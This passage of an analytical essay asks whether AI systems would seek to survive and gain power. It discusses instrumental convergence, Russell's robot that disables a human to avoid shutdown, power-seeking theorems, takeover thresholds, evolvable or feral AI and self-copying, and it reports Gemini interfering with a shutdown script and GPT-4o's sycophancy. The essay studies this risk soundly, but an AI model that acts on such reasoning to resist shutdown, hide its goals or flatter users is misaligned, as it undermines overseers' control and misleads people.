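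These animals are good evidence that intelligence doesn't always come with dominance. They don't show that it can exist without a drive to survive, since elephants and orangutans of both sexes try to stay alive. In a footnote to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry admits that Pinker's example of women has the same limit, because women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals.

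Boudry's essay is about HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. He argues that viewers find HAL's fear of death natural because every agent they knew until recently was a product of evolution. Genes that fail to reach the next generation disappear, so evolution made staying alive a condition for nearly everything else an animal does. A chess program, which has no such history, won't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate, even though it can't win once it is off.

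Another reason the chess program would behave this way is that its model of the world contains only the board, so it can't represent the plug or do anything about it. To find out whether an unevolved system would protect itself, we need an example of one that can represent its off switch and interfere with it.

### Drexler's account of selection

Drexler (2025) gives the most detailed version of the objection in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He argues that what a process selects for determines what exists after it. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every one of our ancestors lived long enough to reproduce, and organisms that didn't passed nothing on.

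Training instead selects parameters and procedures, as Boudry noted, citing Drexler. Even a poor intermediate version of a network is useful, because the next adjustment starts from it. No step rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects training to produce "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role, rather than acting on its own account.

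Drexler also denies that a capable AI service has to be a lasting individual, since short-lived models can do the work with "no persistent, unified entity" among them. He accepts that long projects require memory and accumulated skill, but argues that these can persist without a self. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system pool what they learn and each receives the improvements, so the knowledge remains when one copy is switched off.

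Large projects could work the same way. Some models would draft plans, others would criticize them, and people would choose among the plans. Further models would then carry out limited pieces of the work and check the results. Drexler would limit each model's authority and resources but not its intelligence. He compares this with an ordinary organization, where a planning department can be brilliant without having the power to carry out its plans.

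He does not think any of this makes AI safe. He worries more about systems that, like social media feeds, give people what they appear to want and so harm their judgment and independence. He also allows that a system may come to act as if it wanted to survive. It could learn this from reinforcement learning or from human writing, or designers could build it to keep its goals over time. But he calls such agency "contingent" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently, whereas everything else about an animal rests on its drives.

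Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new title is better because the old one claimed more than his argument supports. In the revision, he writes that arguments for instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions." The condition he has in mind is that the system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them.

He adds that the burden of proof is on people who expect disaster. They must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, he argues, while he only has to show that some capable designs stay under control. This is a sound answer to someone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but it doesn't help much with estimating the risk, which depends on what developers build. Similarly, we learn little about the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant from knowing that safe designs exist, if other designs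 are cheaper.

### Instrumental convergence

The reply to the evolutionary objection is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom defended before most versions of the objection appeared. The thesis is that some means are useful for almost any goal. The usual list is staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these means to fuel, which almost all drivers have to stop for even though they have different destinations.

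This argument doesn't depend on evolution. Nobody inherits an instinct for obtaining passports, but people who want to visit relatives abroad, close a foreign business deal or see the Pyramids apply for one because they know they can't cross the border without it. Similarly, a machine that can predict that being switched off would make it fail at its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The argument also shares Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals. It requires only an agent that has a goal, whatever its source, and is good at finding ways to achieve it.

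Omohundro (2008) applied this reasoning to self-improvement. A system that would benefit greatly from changing its own code, but was prevented by its software environment, would have a motive to break the protection, or to persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. He expected outside restrictions to lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

The case for self-improvement is less secure than the case for the other drives on the list. LawAI's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that the incentives are more complicated than in the classic accounts. A system that can't be sure its improved version will keep the same goals risks creating a powerful opponent, just as people who build AI do. The drive to preserve its goals, which is also on the list, therefore gives it a reason not to improve itself.

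### The argument about coffee

Russell argued that even a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee would have a reason to preserve itself, because it can't fetch coffee "if it's dead." *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook exchange from 2019 in which he debated the point with LeCun, Zador and others.

Russell's version was a small decision problem. A robot receives a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of being switched off is 2 percent, the robot succeeds 98 percent of the time without pressing the button and 100 percent of the time if it presses the button first. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell stressed that he had put no hatred,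 emotion or survival instinct into the problem.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or may have built other robots to protect them. In the example, if pressing the button leads to retaliation that stops the robot one time in ten, its chance of success falls to 90 percent, and it does better to leave the human alone. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, like someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s could have been a 3. Both were right. Russell had proved that an incentive to disable people can arise without any evolved drive, but showing that the incentive outweighs the risks requires facts about the real world.

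LeCun didn't dispute the logic either. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people could build a superintelligent machine but were foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. He said designers would also include terms forbidding harm in its objective, and a way to add more when problems appear. If all this failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to defeat it.

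In Russell's example, the robot gains only 2 percentage points by pressing the button, so a penalty worth a twentieth of a cup of coffee would be enough to stop it. But designers have to think of the penalty beforehand. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing what to show people by maximizing their clicks, and Russell took this as evidence for his own side. The company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and it had to discover this from the results. LeCun could answer that Facebook did correct the mistake. Premise 4 raises the question of whether people could do the same with a system that had a reason to prevent the correction.

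LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. That may be true of animals, which often fail to act in their own interests. But in a machine that plans well, an instrumental goal is as strong as its contribution to the final goal. A robot fetching coffee, for example, can have an extremely strong goal of staying switched on that disappears once it has delivered the coffee.

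Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who moderated the debate, thought the dispute depended on whether people can give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, but Russell might not. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who has studied the subject mathematically, wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but that the debate was confused and probably didn't change many minds.

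### An example with four outcomes

Russell's robot has one particular goal, but we need some way to count goals before we can say that *most* goals give a machine reason to avoid shutdown.

Suppose that an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know what it values, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 percent of the time.

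The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses among the three outcomes | 75% |
| Chance selects one of the three outcomes | 50% |
| Shutdown also leads to three outcomes, and chance selects one | 83% |
| Resisting shutdown costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Resisting shutdown costs 0.5 | 27% |
| The deadline has passed and nothing afterwards matters | Never, since all outcomes are equally good |
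| Training makes shutdown the best outcome in 90% of cases | 7.5% |
| Training makes finishing the task the best outcome, and only a running agent can finish it | 100% |

The second row shows that the advantage comes from being able to choose. If chance selects the outcome, the agent can expect only the average of the three values, which is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it. The third row addresses an objection by allowing the world to turn out in several ways after a shutdown too. Staying on is then even more attractive, because an agent that has been shut down can't influence which outcome occurs.

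Boudry's proposed "non-resistance clause" is a penalty for disobeying. He would tell an AI never to resist shutdown or reprogramming, and reduce its reward to zero if it did. This would work perfectly in the example, because no outcome has a value below zero. Outside the example, somebody has to specify what counts as resistance. An agent that hides a fault from its operators may never be ordered to shut down, so it never has to disobey.

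Boudry also recommends that developers give AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals. A deadline removes the incentive to stay on once it has passed, as LeCun said about the coffee, but not before. Uncertainty can make the incentive last longer. If the robot estimates a 1 percent chance that it delivered the cup to the wrong desk, it gains a little by staying on to check. A small penalty for disobedience would outweigh that gain, so the two measures work better together.

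The last two rows cover trained agents. In one, training makes the agent prefer to accept shutdown in nine cases out of ten, and its values are random in the tenth, so staying on is best in 7.5 percent of cases. In the other, developers have trained the agent only to finish what it starts, so staying on is always best. Random values are therefore a poor guide to a trained system, since training can change how often staying on is best to almost anything between never and always.

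### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned this kind of example into a general theory. It uses Markov decision processes, simplified worlds consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

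They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can earn from that state on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. The average is over many possible reward functions.

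If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state of permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

The argument does not require rewards to be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. In the example with four outcomes, four different values can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest value falls on shutdown in 6 arrangements and on another outcome in 18. So for any four different values, staying on leads to the highest value in three times as many arrangements as shutting down.

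Their theorems extend the result to much larger worlds. If one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many reassignments favour the larger set. For an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, they show that most reward functions favour avoiding any one permanent state when several others are available. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but it will tend not to stay there for ever. An agent can't leave shutdown, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

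Turner and colleagues conclude that tendencies to seek power and avoid shutdown come from the structure of the environment and "not from anthropomorphism". This answers the claim that only an evolved creature could have reason to avoid shutdown. The result doesn't show how real systems behave, and Turner and colleagues are clear about most of its limitations.

The theorems concern optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. No language model has an optimal policy for anything as complicated as running an office. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to agents that fall short of the optimum by a limited amount. To apply these results to a trained system, we would still need to know that it comes close to maximizing some reward function.

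"Most" also refers to a count of reassignments, not a probability. Turner and colleagues caution in a footnote that some reward functions may be more likely than others, and they acknowledge in the discussion that designers usually try to specify good ones. They reply that this may be hard to do, and they may be right, but the theorems don't prove it.

In the theorems, "power" means keeping options open, which is often harmless. An optimal robot tends not to smash a vase, because an intact vase leaves it more options. The paper says that nobody yet understands formally when agents seeking this kind of power take it from others. It also describes a world where, under most reward functions, gaining power is not worth the detour.

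### Refinements by Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney

Several philosophers have tried to find out how much of the argument still holds given these limits. As *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* explains, Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that people often conflate: that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, and that superintelligent agents will therefore pursue it. In the summary of his 2012 paper, Bostrom gives the first claim as the reason for the second, that such agents "will pursue similar intermediary goals". But whether it makes sense to pursue something useful also depends on the drawbacks and dangers of getting it. A million dollars would help most people with most of their plans, yet very few rob banks to get it.

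Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks which choices rationality would then favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. The table above contains simple cases of the first and last. He doesn't find a general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His assumption is also generous to Bostrom, since an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have random desires.

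David Thorstad examined the theorems in the same year and argued that they don't show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity, although people cite them for that claim. An agent can prefer to keep its options open without disempowering anyone, as an office assistant does when it saves a copy of a file before editing it.

Christian Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic. In 2025 he concluded that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not allow many predictions, because we often can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. Suppose an agent can control either a country's electricity grid or its newspapers. It gains more from the grid if it needs energy, and more from the newspapers if it needs votes.

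Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who controls the grid, the newspapers and everything else can achieve nearly any goal, so the ranking no longer depends on what they want. Suppose an agent can achieve 60 percent of what it wants by cooperating with people, everything by taking over, and nothing if the attempt fails. It should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. If it could achieve 95 percent by cooperating, it would need a chance above 95 percent. So the incentive to take over is weak for systems that people can easily stop, and it gets stronger as systems become more capable or as their goals diverge from ours. Superintelligence therefore matters to the argument in a way that narrower dangerous abilities may not.

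### Long tasks and persistent goals

All these arguments assume an agent that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Drexler objects that developers can get the benefits of AI without building such an agent. One answer is the claim in the title of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. To finish a project that takes months, a system has to notice unforeseen obstacles and find ways around them. A system that keeps doing this can be said to want the result, at least from the intentional stance.

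The incentive to prevent interruptions also grows with the length of the task. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each day that somebody cancels the work, a task that takes a year has about a 31 percent chance of being cancelled. An agent that cared only about finishing would therefore have much more to gain from preventing cancellation during a year-long task than during a one-day task.

A commenter in the same discussion concedes that language models don't seem to have consistent preferences over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. This is close to Drexler's view of present systems. The disagreement is about what happens as companies ask for longer and more independent work. Drexler can reply that a project may last for years while each model works on it for ten minutes, and that wanting to finish a project is different from wanting to exist.

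He also warns against assuming that a trained system values reward. Reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters during training, and a program trained to win a game may place no value on playing again. Turner's theorems are about policies that maximize a reward function, so they do not directly describe systems trained with one. But training can leave a system with a strong tendency to finish what it has started, which is apparently why Gemini interfered with the script in the shutdown experiments.

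Dividing the work among many short-lived models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a plan can itself include measures that make the project hard to stop. Suppose one model drafts plans for a year-long project and another scores them by how likely they are to succeed. The highest scores may go to plans that store backups in several countries and include contracts that make cancellation expensive. Neither model would need a drive to survive, and both could be switched off once the plan was written. In Drexler's arrangement, people would still choose the plan, so they could reject it if they understood what the backups and contracts were for.

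## Could AI systems themselves undergo natural selection?

Drexler observes that training selects parameters, not whole systems, but this covers only part of a model's history. After training, developers may run thousands of copies of a model, build later models from it, or withdraw it. If this amounts to natural selection, AI systems could acquire drives for survival and power much as animals did, and the evolutionary objection would become a reason to worry. The novelist Samuel Butler raised the idea in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when he predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

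### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.

None of these mentions DNA or living things, so anything that meets all three will evolve. The same is true of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

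change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait's value between an individual and its copies, and E is the average over all individuals.

For example, suppose that half of all AI agents break rules when they benefit from it (z = 1) and half never do (z = 0). Companies make three copies of each rule-breaker and two of each obedient agent. The first term is then 0.25 / 2.5, or 0.1, so the share of rule-breakers rises from 50 to 60 percent. But if developers retrain a third of the rule-breaking copies to obey, the second term is −0.2 and the share falls to 40 percent. A trait can therefore become rarer even while selection favours it, if developers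 retrain enough of the copies.

### Competition and selfishness

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also led the attempt to define AGI, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects variation because companies and armies will want agents for different purposes. Heredity requires only that new systems resemble old ones, which they will if developers modify an existing model or reuse its training data. He expects fitness to differ because people copy whatever works best. As an example, he notes that Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and that Microsoft built a later browser on the same technology.

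Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually produces selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. A gene that made male lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an individual spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends to be selfish.

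Hendrycks thinks competition will have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies that check every decision will also fall behind those that don't, so people will gradually hand over control. A new generation of AI systems might take minutes to produce instead of decades. One careful developer could not prevent this, because less careful ones would outcompete it. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination might prevent it.

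His definition of selfishness is too broad to support his conclusion. He counts an AI system that takes over someone's job as often behaving selfishly, but tractors also spread at the expense of farm workers, and they don't resist being scrapped. His example of the two companies is more worrying because it predicts a specific kind of misconduct. Whether that prediction comes true depends on the penalties. If a breach of the law earns $10,000 and regulators detect one in twenty, a $100,000 fine costs $5,000 per breach on average, so the lawbreaking agent is still the better investment. A $300,000 fine would raise the average cost to $15,000 and make the breach unprofitable.

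### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They start from the fact that the conditions are minimal. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Animals that inherit small random variations from their parents are typical cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't vary.

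AI development differs from the typical cases on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
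| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose, with a purpose in mind |

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks leaves the source of variation unclear. When cells copy DNA, they make at most about one error in ten billion letters per generation. Computers can copy a file perfectly, so most of the variation in AI systems has to come from something other than copying errors. So far it has come from designers who have some idea of what a change will do.

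Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection becomes less effective when inheritance from many sources tangles the lines of descent, but such inheritance can also make evolution faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the example of bacteria, which become resistant to antibiotics by taking in genes that evolved in very different bacteria. An AI system could similarly find and add code that helps it copy itself. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models how AI agents adapt, distinguishes Darwinian evolution, where selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, where later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. A program can pass on learned skills as a file, whereas animals can't pass them on through their genes.

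The first three rows of the table therefore show that AI evolution is unusual but not that it is safe. The argument depends on the last row, and Boudry and Friederich agree that who does the selecting matters most.

### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression. Aggression might help a wild animal, but people often kill dogs that attack someone, or at least keep them from breeding.

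Boudry and Friederich use this to accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes dog breeding, to argue that AI systems undergo natural selection, but then relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms breed, to argue that they will become selfish. In an appendix, he says the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That may be true in biology, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

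At present, AI systems are clearly on the domesticated side. OpenAI decided what to build as GPT-5 and when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models for computers. Some developers use programs that automatically vary and select candidate solutions, but people start these programs and decide what to do with the results.

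Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, for example, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

However, a breeder in a competitive market may not get what they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that competing airlines became much safer because passengers prefer airlines that don't crash and regulators investigate accidents. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

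These examples show that competition doesn't always undermine safety. They are less reassuring about harms that customers don't notice or don't suffer. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and the victims include paying passengers. If an AI agent quietly breaks the law for a customer, the customer benefits and someone else is harmed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has far more uses than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well. They reply that breeders have always worked without understanding heredity, but admit that this carried risks. Potato breeders, for instance, often found that a dormant gene had made a new variety poisonous.

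Another objection is that an intelligent system, unlike a dog bred for its temperament, might work out which traits its breeders are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that is already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. Their reply works against the claim that selfishness originally comes from evolution. But instrumental convergence, which they leave aside, could give a system a reason to hide its goals without any history of natural selection.

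Boudry and Friederich concede that all this holds only while people control reproduction. If AI systems started to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off after many generations. They add that a system intelligent enough to plan its own improvements would be its own breeder, so it would not be evolving blindly either. Its changes would then not be due to natural selection, but people would still have lost control.

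### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argued that the possibility raised by this concession may soon become real. (Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, is not the philosopher Vincent Müller.) Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), defines evolvable AI as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution." It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich make much the same distinction between domesticated and feral systems.

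Tierra is a simulated ecosystem in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the programs produce parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races without anyone telling them what to evolve. Tierra is harmless because the programs can't leave the simulation, but it shows that selfish replicators can evolve in a computer.

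Müller and colleagues consider human-level intelligence an arbitrary threshold for danger. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. According to the statement, AI systems that replicate efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need, because both use the same ones. If so, this kind of risk does not require superintelligence and can be described without the term.

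They also think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders select cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't affect how easily a farmer can control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may make the systems better at escaping control.

Imperfect attempts to stop a replicating system could make matters worse. Suppose there are a million copies of a feral program, and 100 of them vary in a way that makes them hard to detect. A clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-detect ones.

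| | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-detect copies |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 |
| After one clean-up | 9,999 | 50 |
| After two | about 100 | 25 |
| After three | about 1 | about 12 |

The third clean-up leaves only about 13 copies, but nearly all are hard to detect, and their descendants will be too. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

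### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", a shorter version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that evolution in the wild would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. They had said that some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, with the Darwin Gödel Machine as their main example. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of programming problems used as tests, so the process is breeding rather than evolution in the wild.

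He is right about who chose the tests, but a breeder's test may not select for what the breeder wants. An agent that found a way to cheat on the programming problems would also leave more descendants, at least until someone noticed.

Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. When a company publishes a model's parameters, thousands of people can modify and copy it, and some will select for skill at hacking or avoiding filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs, and their varied tastes produced many breeds instead of one, often without anyone planning it. On his view, an AI system that someone has selected for hacking is a weapon made by humans, not a product of blind evolution.

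This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the two sides are partly arguing about labels. A model selected for evading filters may be hard to control whether or not we call its selection blind.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeding alone could go wrong because developers will have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1 percent chance of catching the failure. At 100 million uses a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Boudry replies that, until modern genetics, breeders also judged animals only by what they could see. But unlike a rare dangerous flaw in one dog, a flaw in a model is present in every copy.

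The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to self-copy didn't evolve, but they say it could allow a transition to an ecosystem. Copying alone would not be enough, because identical copies can't evolve, as Boudry and Friederich noted about computer viruses. The copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

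They are less persuasive when they invoke the precautionary principle, according to which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage. They infer that society must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution has downsides too, citing Denmark and the United Kingdom's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He allows an exception for catastrophes that can't be reversed. Even if the principle is right, it concerns how to respond to a risk and can't help us estimate how large the risk is.

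If feral AI appears, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has lasted for decades without a permanent winner. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That comparison fits an AI system that depends on people to run its power stations, but the worry about shared resources concerns competitors, which have less reason to spare each other. Boudry mentions that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction, but he thinks people could use obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones. His forecast therefore depends on the obedient systems staying obedient and being at least as capable as the ones they hunt.

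A second letter in PNAS proposes a way to find out how close a system is to evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties for regulators to check:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, retraining or merging models.
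- Some variants do better than others, for instance in benchmarks, in the market or at avoiding detection.
- The system has access to the outside world, such as a web browser or rented computers.

The first four properties restate Lewontin's conditions for software, and the fifth concerns how much damage could result. Many ordinary products already have several of them. An assistant that edits its own notes and searches the web has persistence, change and access, but it can't start copies of itself. Rana and Singh would set firm limits on self-copying, including a ban on systems that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. These rules would be more useful than arguing about whether AI development is "really" Darwinian, because an inspector can check whether a program can rent a server.

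### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. They found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The case clearly involves variation, since the two models differed noticeably in manner. It also involves differential fitness, at least in the sense of survival, because a trait that users liked kept GPT-4o in service. But restoring a model doesn't create offspring, and a trait that helps a model survive won't spread through reproduction unless that model has offspring.

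Heredity requires that later models acquire the trait. This happened to some extent, since OpenAI announced in the same month that it would make GPT-5 warmer. GPT-5 did not descend from the older model in any simple way, and its developers changed it in response to users' comments. Hendrycks counts resemblance produced this way as heredity, while Boudry and Friederich consider it untypical of natural selection. The case therefore meets all three conditions, though it meets the heredity condition only loosely.

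It was still domestication, because OpenAI decided both to remove the model and to bring it back. But a breeder can control which animals reproduce without intending the result. Darwin called this "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A farmer who keeps the best animals may change a breed over the years without planning to.

GPT-4o had already provided an example in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update after a few days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter people, but it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it later said had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Here selection acted on the model's parameters during training, whereas the protests in August affected the survival of a whole model.

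Something similar could happen whenever a company chooses between versions of a model. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but one is slightly more flattering, and users prefer it in 52 percent of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, that lead is far too large to be due to chance. The company releases the more popular version, perhaps without knowing why people like it, and builds the next one from it. After ten such choices, the model may flatter people far more than anyone at the company would have wanted.

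Boudry can accept all this. He attributes the sycophancy of today's models to what companies, regulators and consumers reward, and he compares models bred to hold people's attention with cigarettes designed to be addictive. He denies only that this shows a drive for survival, and nothing about GPT-4o suggests that it had one.

But a trait can protect a system without any such drive. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that some AI systems would become so involved in their users' personal lives that people would find it harder to deactivate them. In August 2025, users resisted the removal of GPT-4o. The model didn't need a plan, or even any information about its removal, for this to happen. OpenAI still withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, which was fairly cheap because few people used it by then. A model that most customers were attached to would be much more expensive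 to withdraw, even if its developers had found a serious fault.

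## Does training on human text make AI psychology human-like?

Language models did not evolve as humans did, but they learn from human writing. People write about fear, ambition, jealousy and loyalty, and a model trained to continue their writing may reproduce these patterns without the biology that first caused them.

Boudry and Pinker can't infer that a machine lacks a survival instinct just because it never evolved, since it may have picked one up from the human text it was trained on. People who expect a superintelligence to have alien goals face a similar problem, because a model that picks up human ambition may pick up human conscience too.

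### Three kinds of resemblance

Suppose a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off. Someone who calls this human-like could mean any of three things:

- The output resembles a human's. A frightened person might write the same sentence.
- An internal state plays the same causal role as fear. Threats produce it, and it changes what the system does, for example by making it avoid whoever made the threat.
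- The state is felt.

The first claim helps us a little in predicting behaviour, because we can infer from it what the chatbot is likely to write in similar conversations. The second helps most, because a state that works like fear should also affect behaviour in situations nobody has tried yet. The last claim matters morally but, as Häggström's reply to Searle showed, it doesn't help us predict behaviour.

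Human-like AI output is easy to find. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, identified 17 human-like behaviours in the responses of older ChatGPT models, including expressions of empathy and references to a body. But they counted "I apologize for the confusion" as one example, and they wrote 100 prompts to bring out such behaviour, including one that told the model it was a child on Christmas morning.

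Evidence about causal roles is harder to get. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing the video game Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse at those times, as people's does when they panic. However, poor reasoning could instead have led to the expressions of panic by putting the model in worse positions in the game.

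### The role-play account

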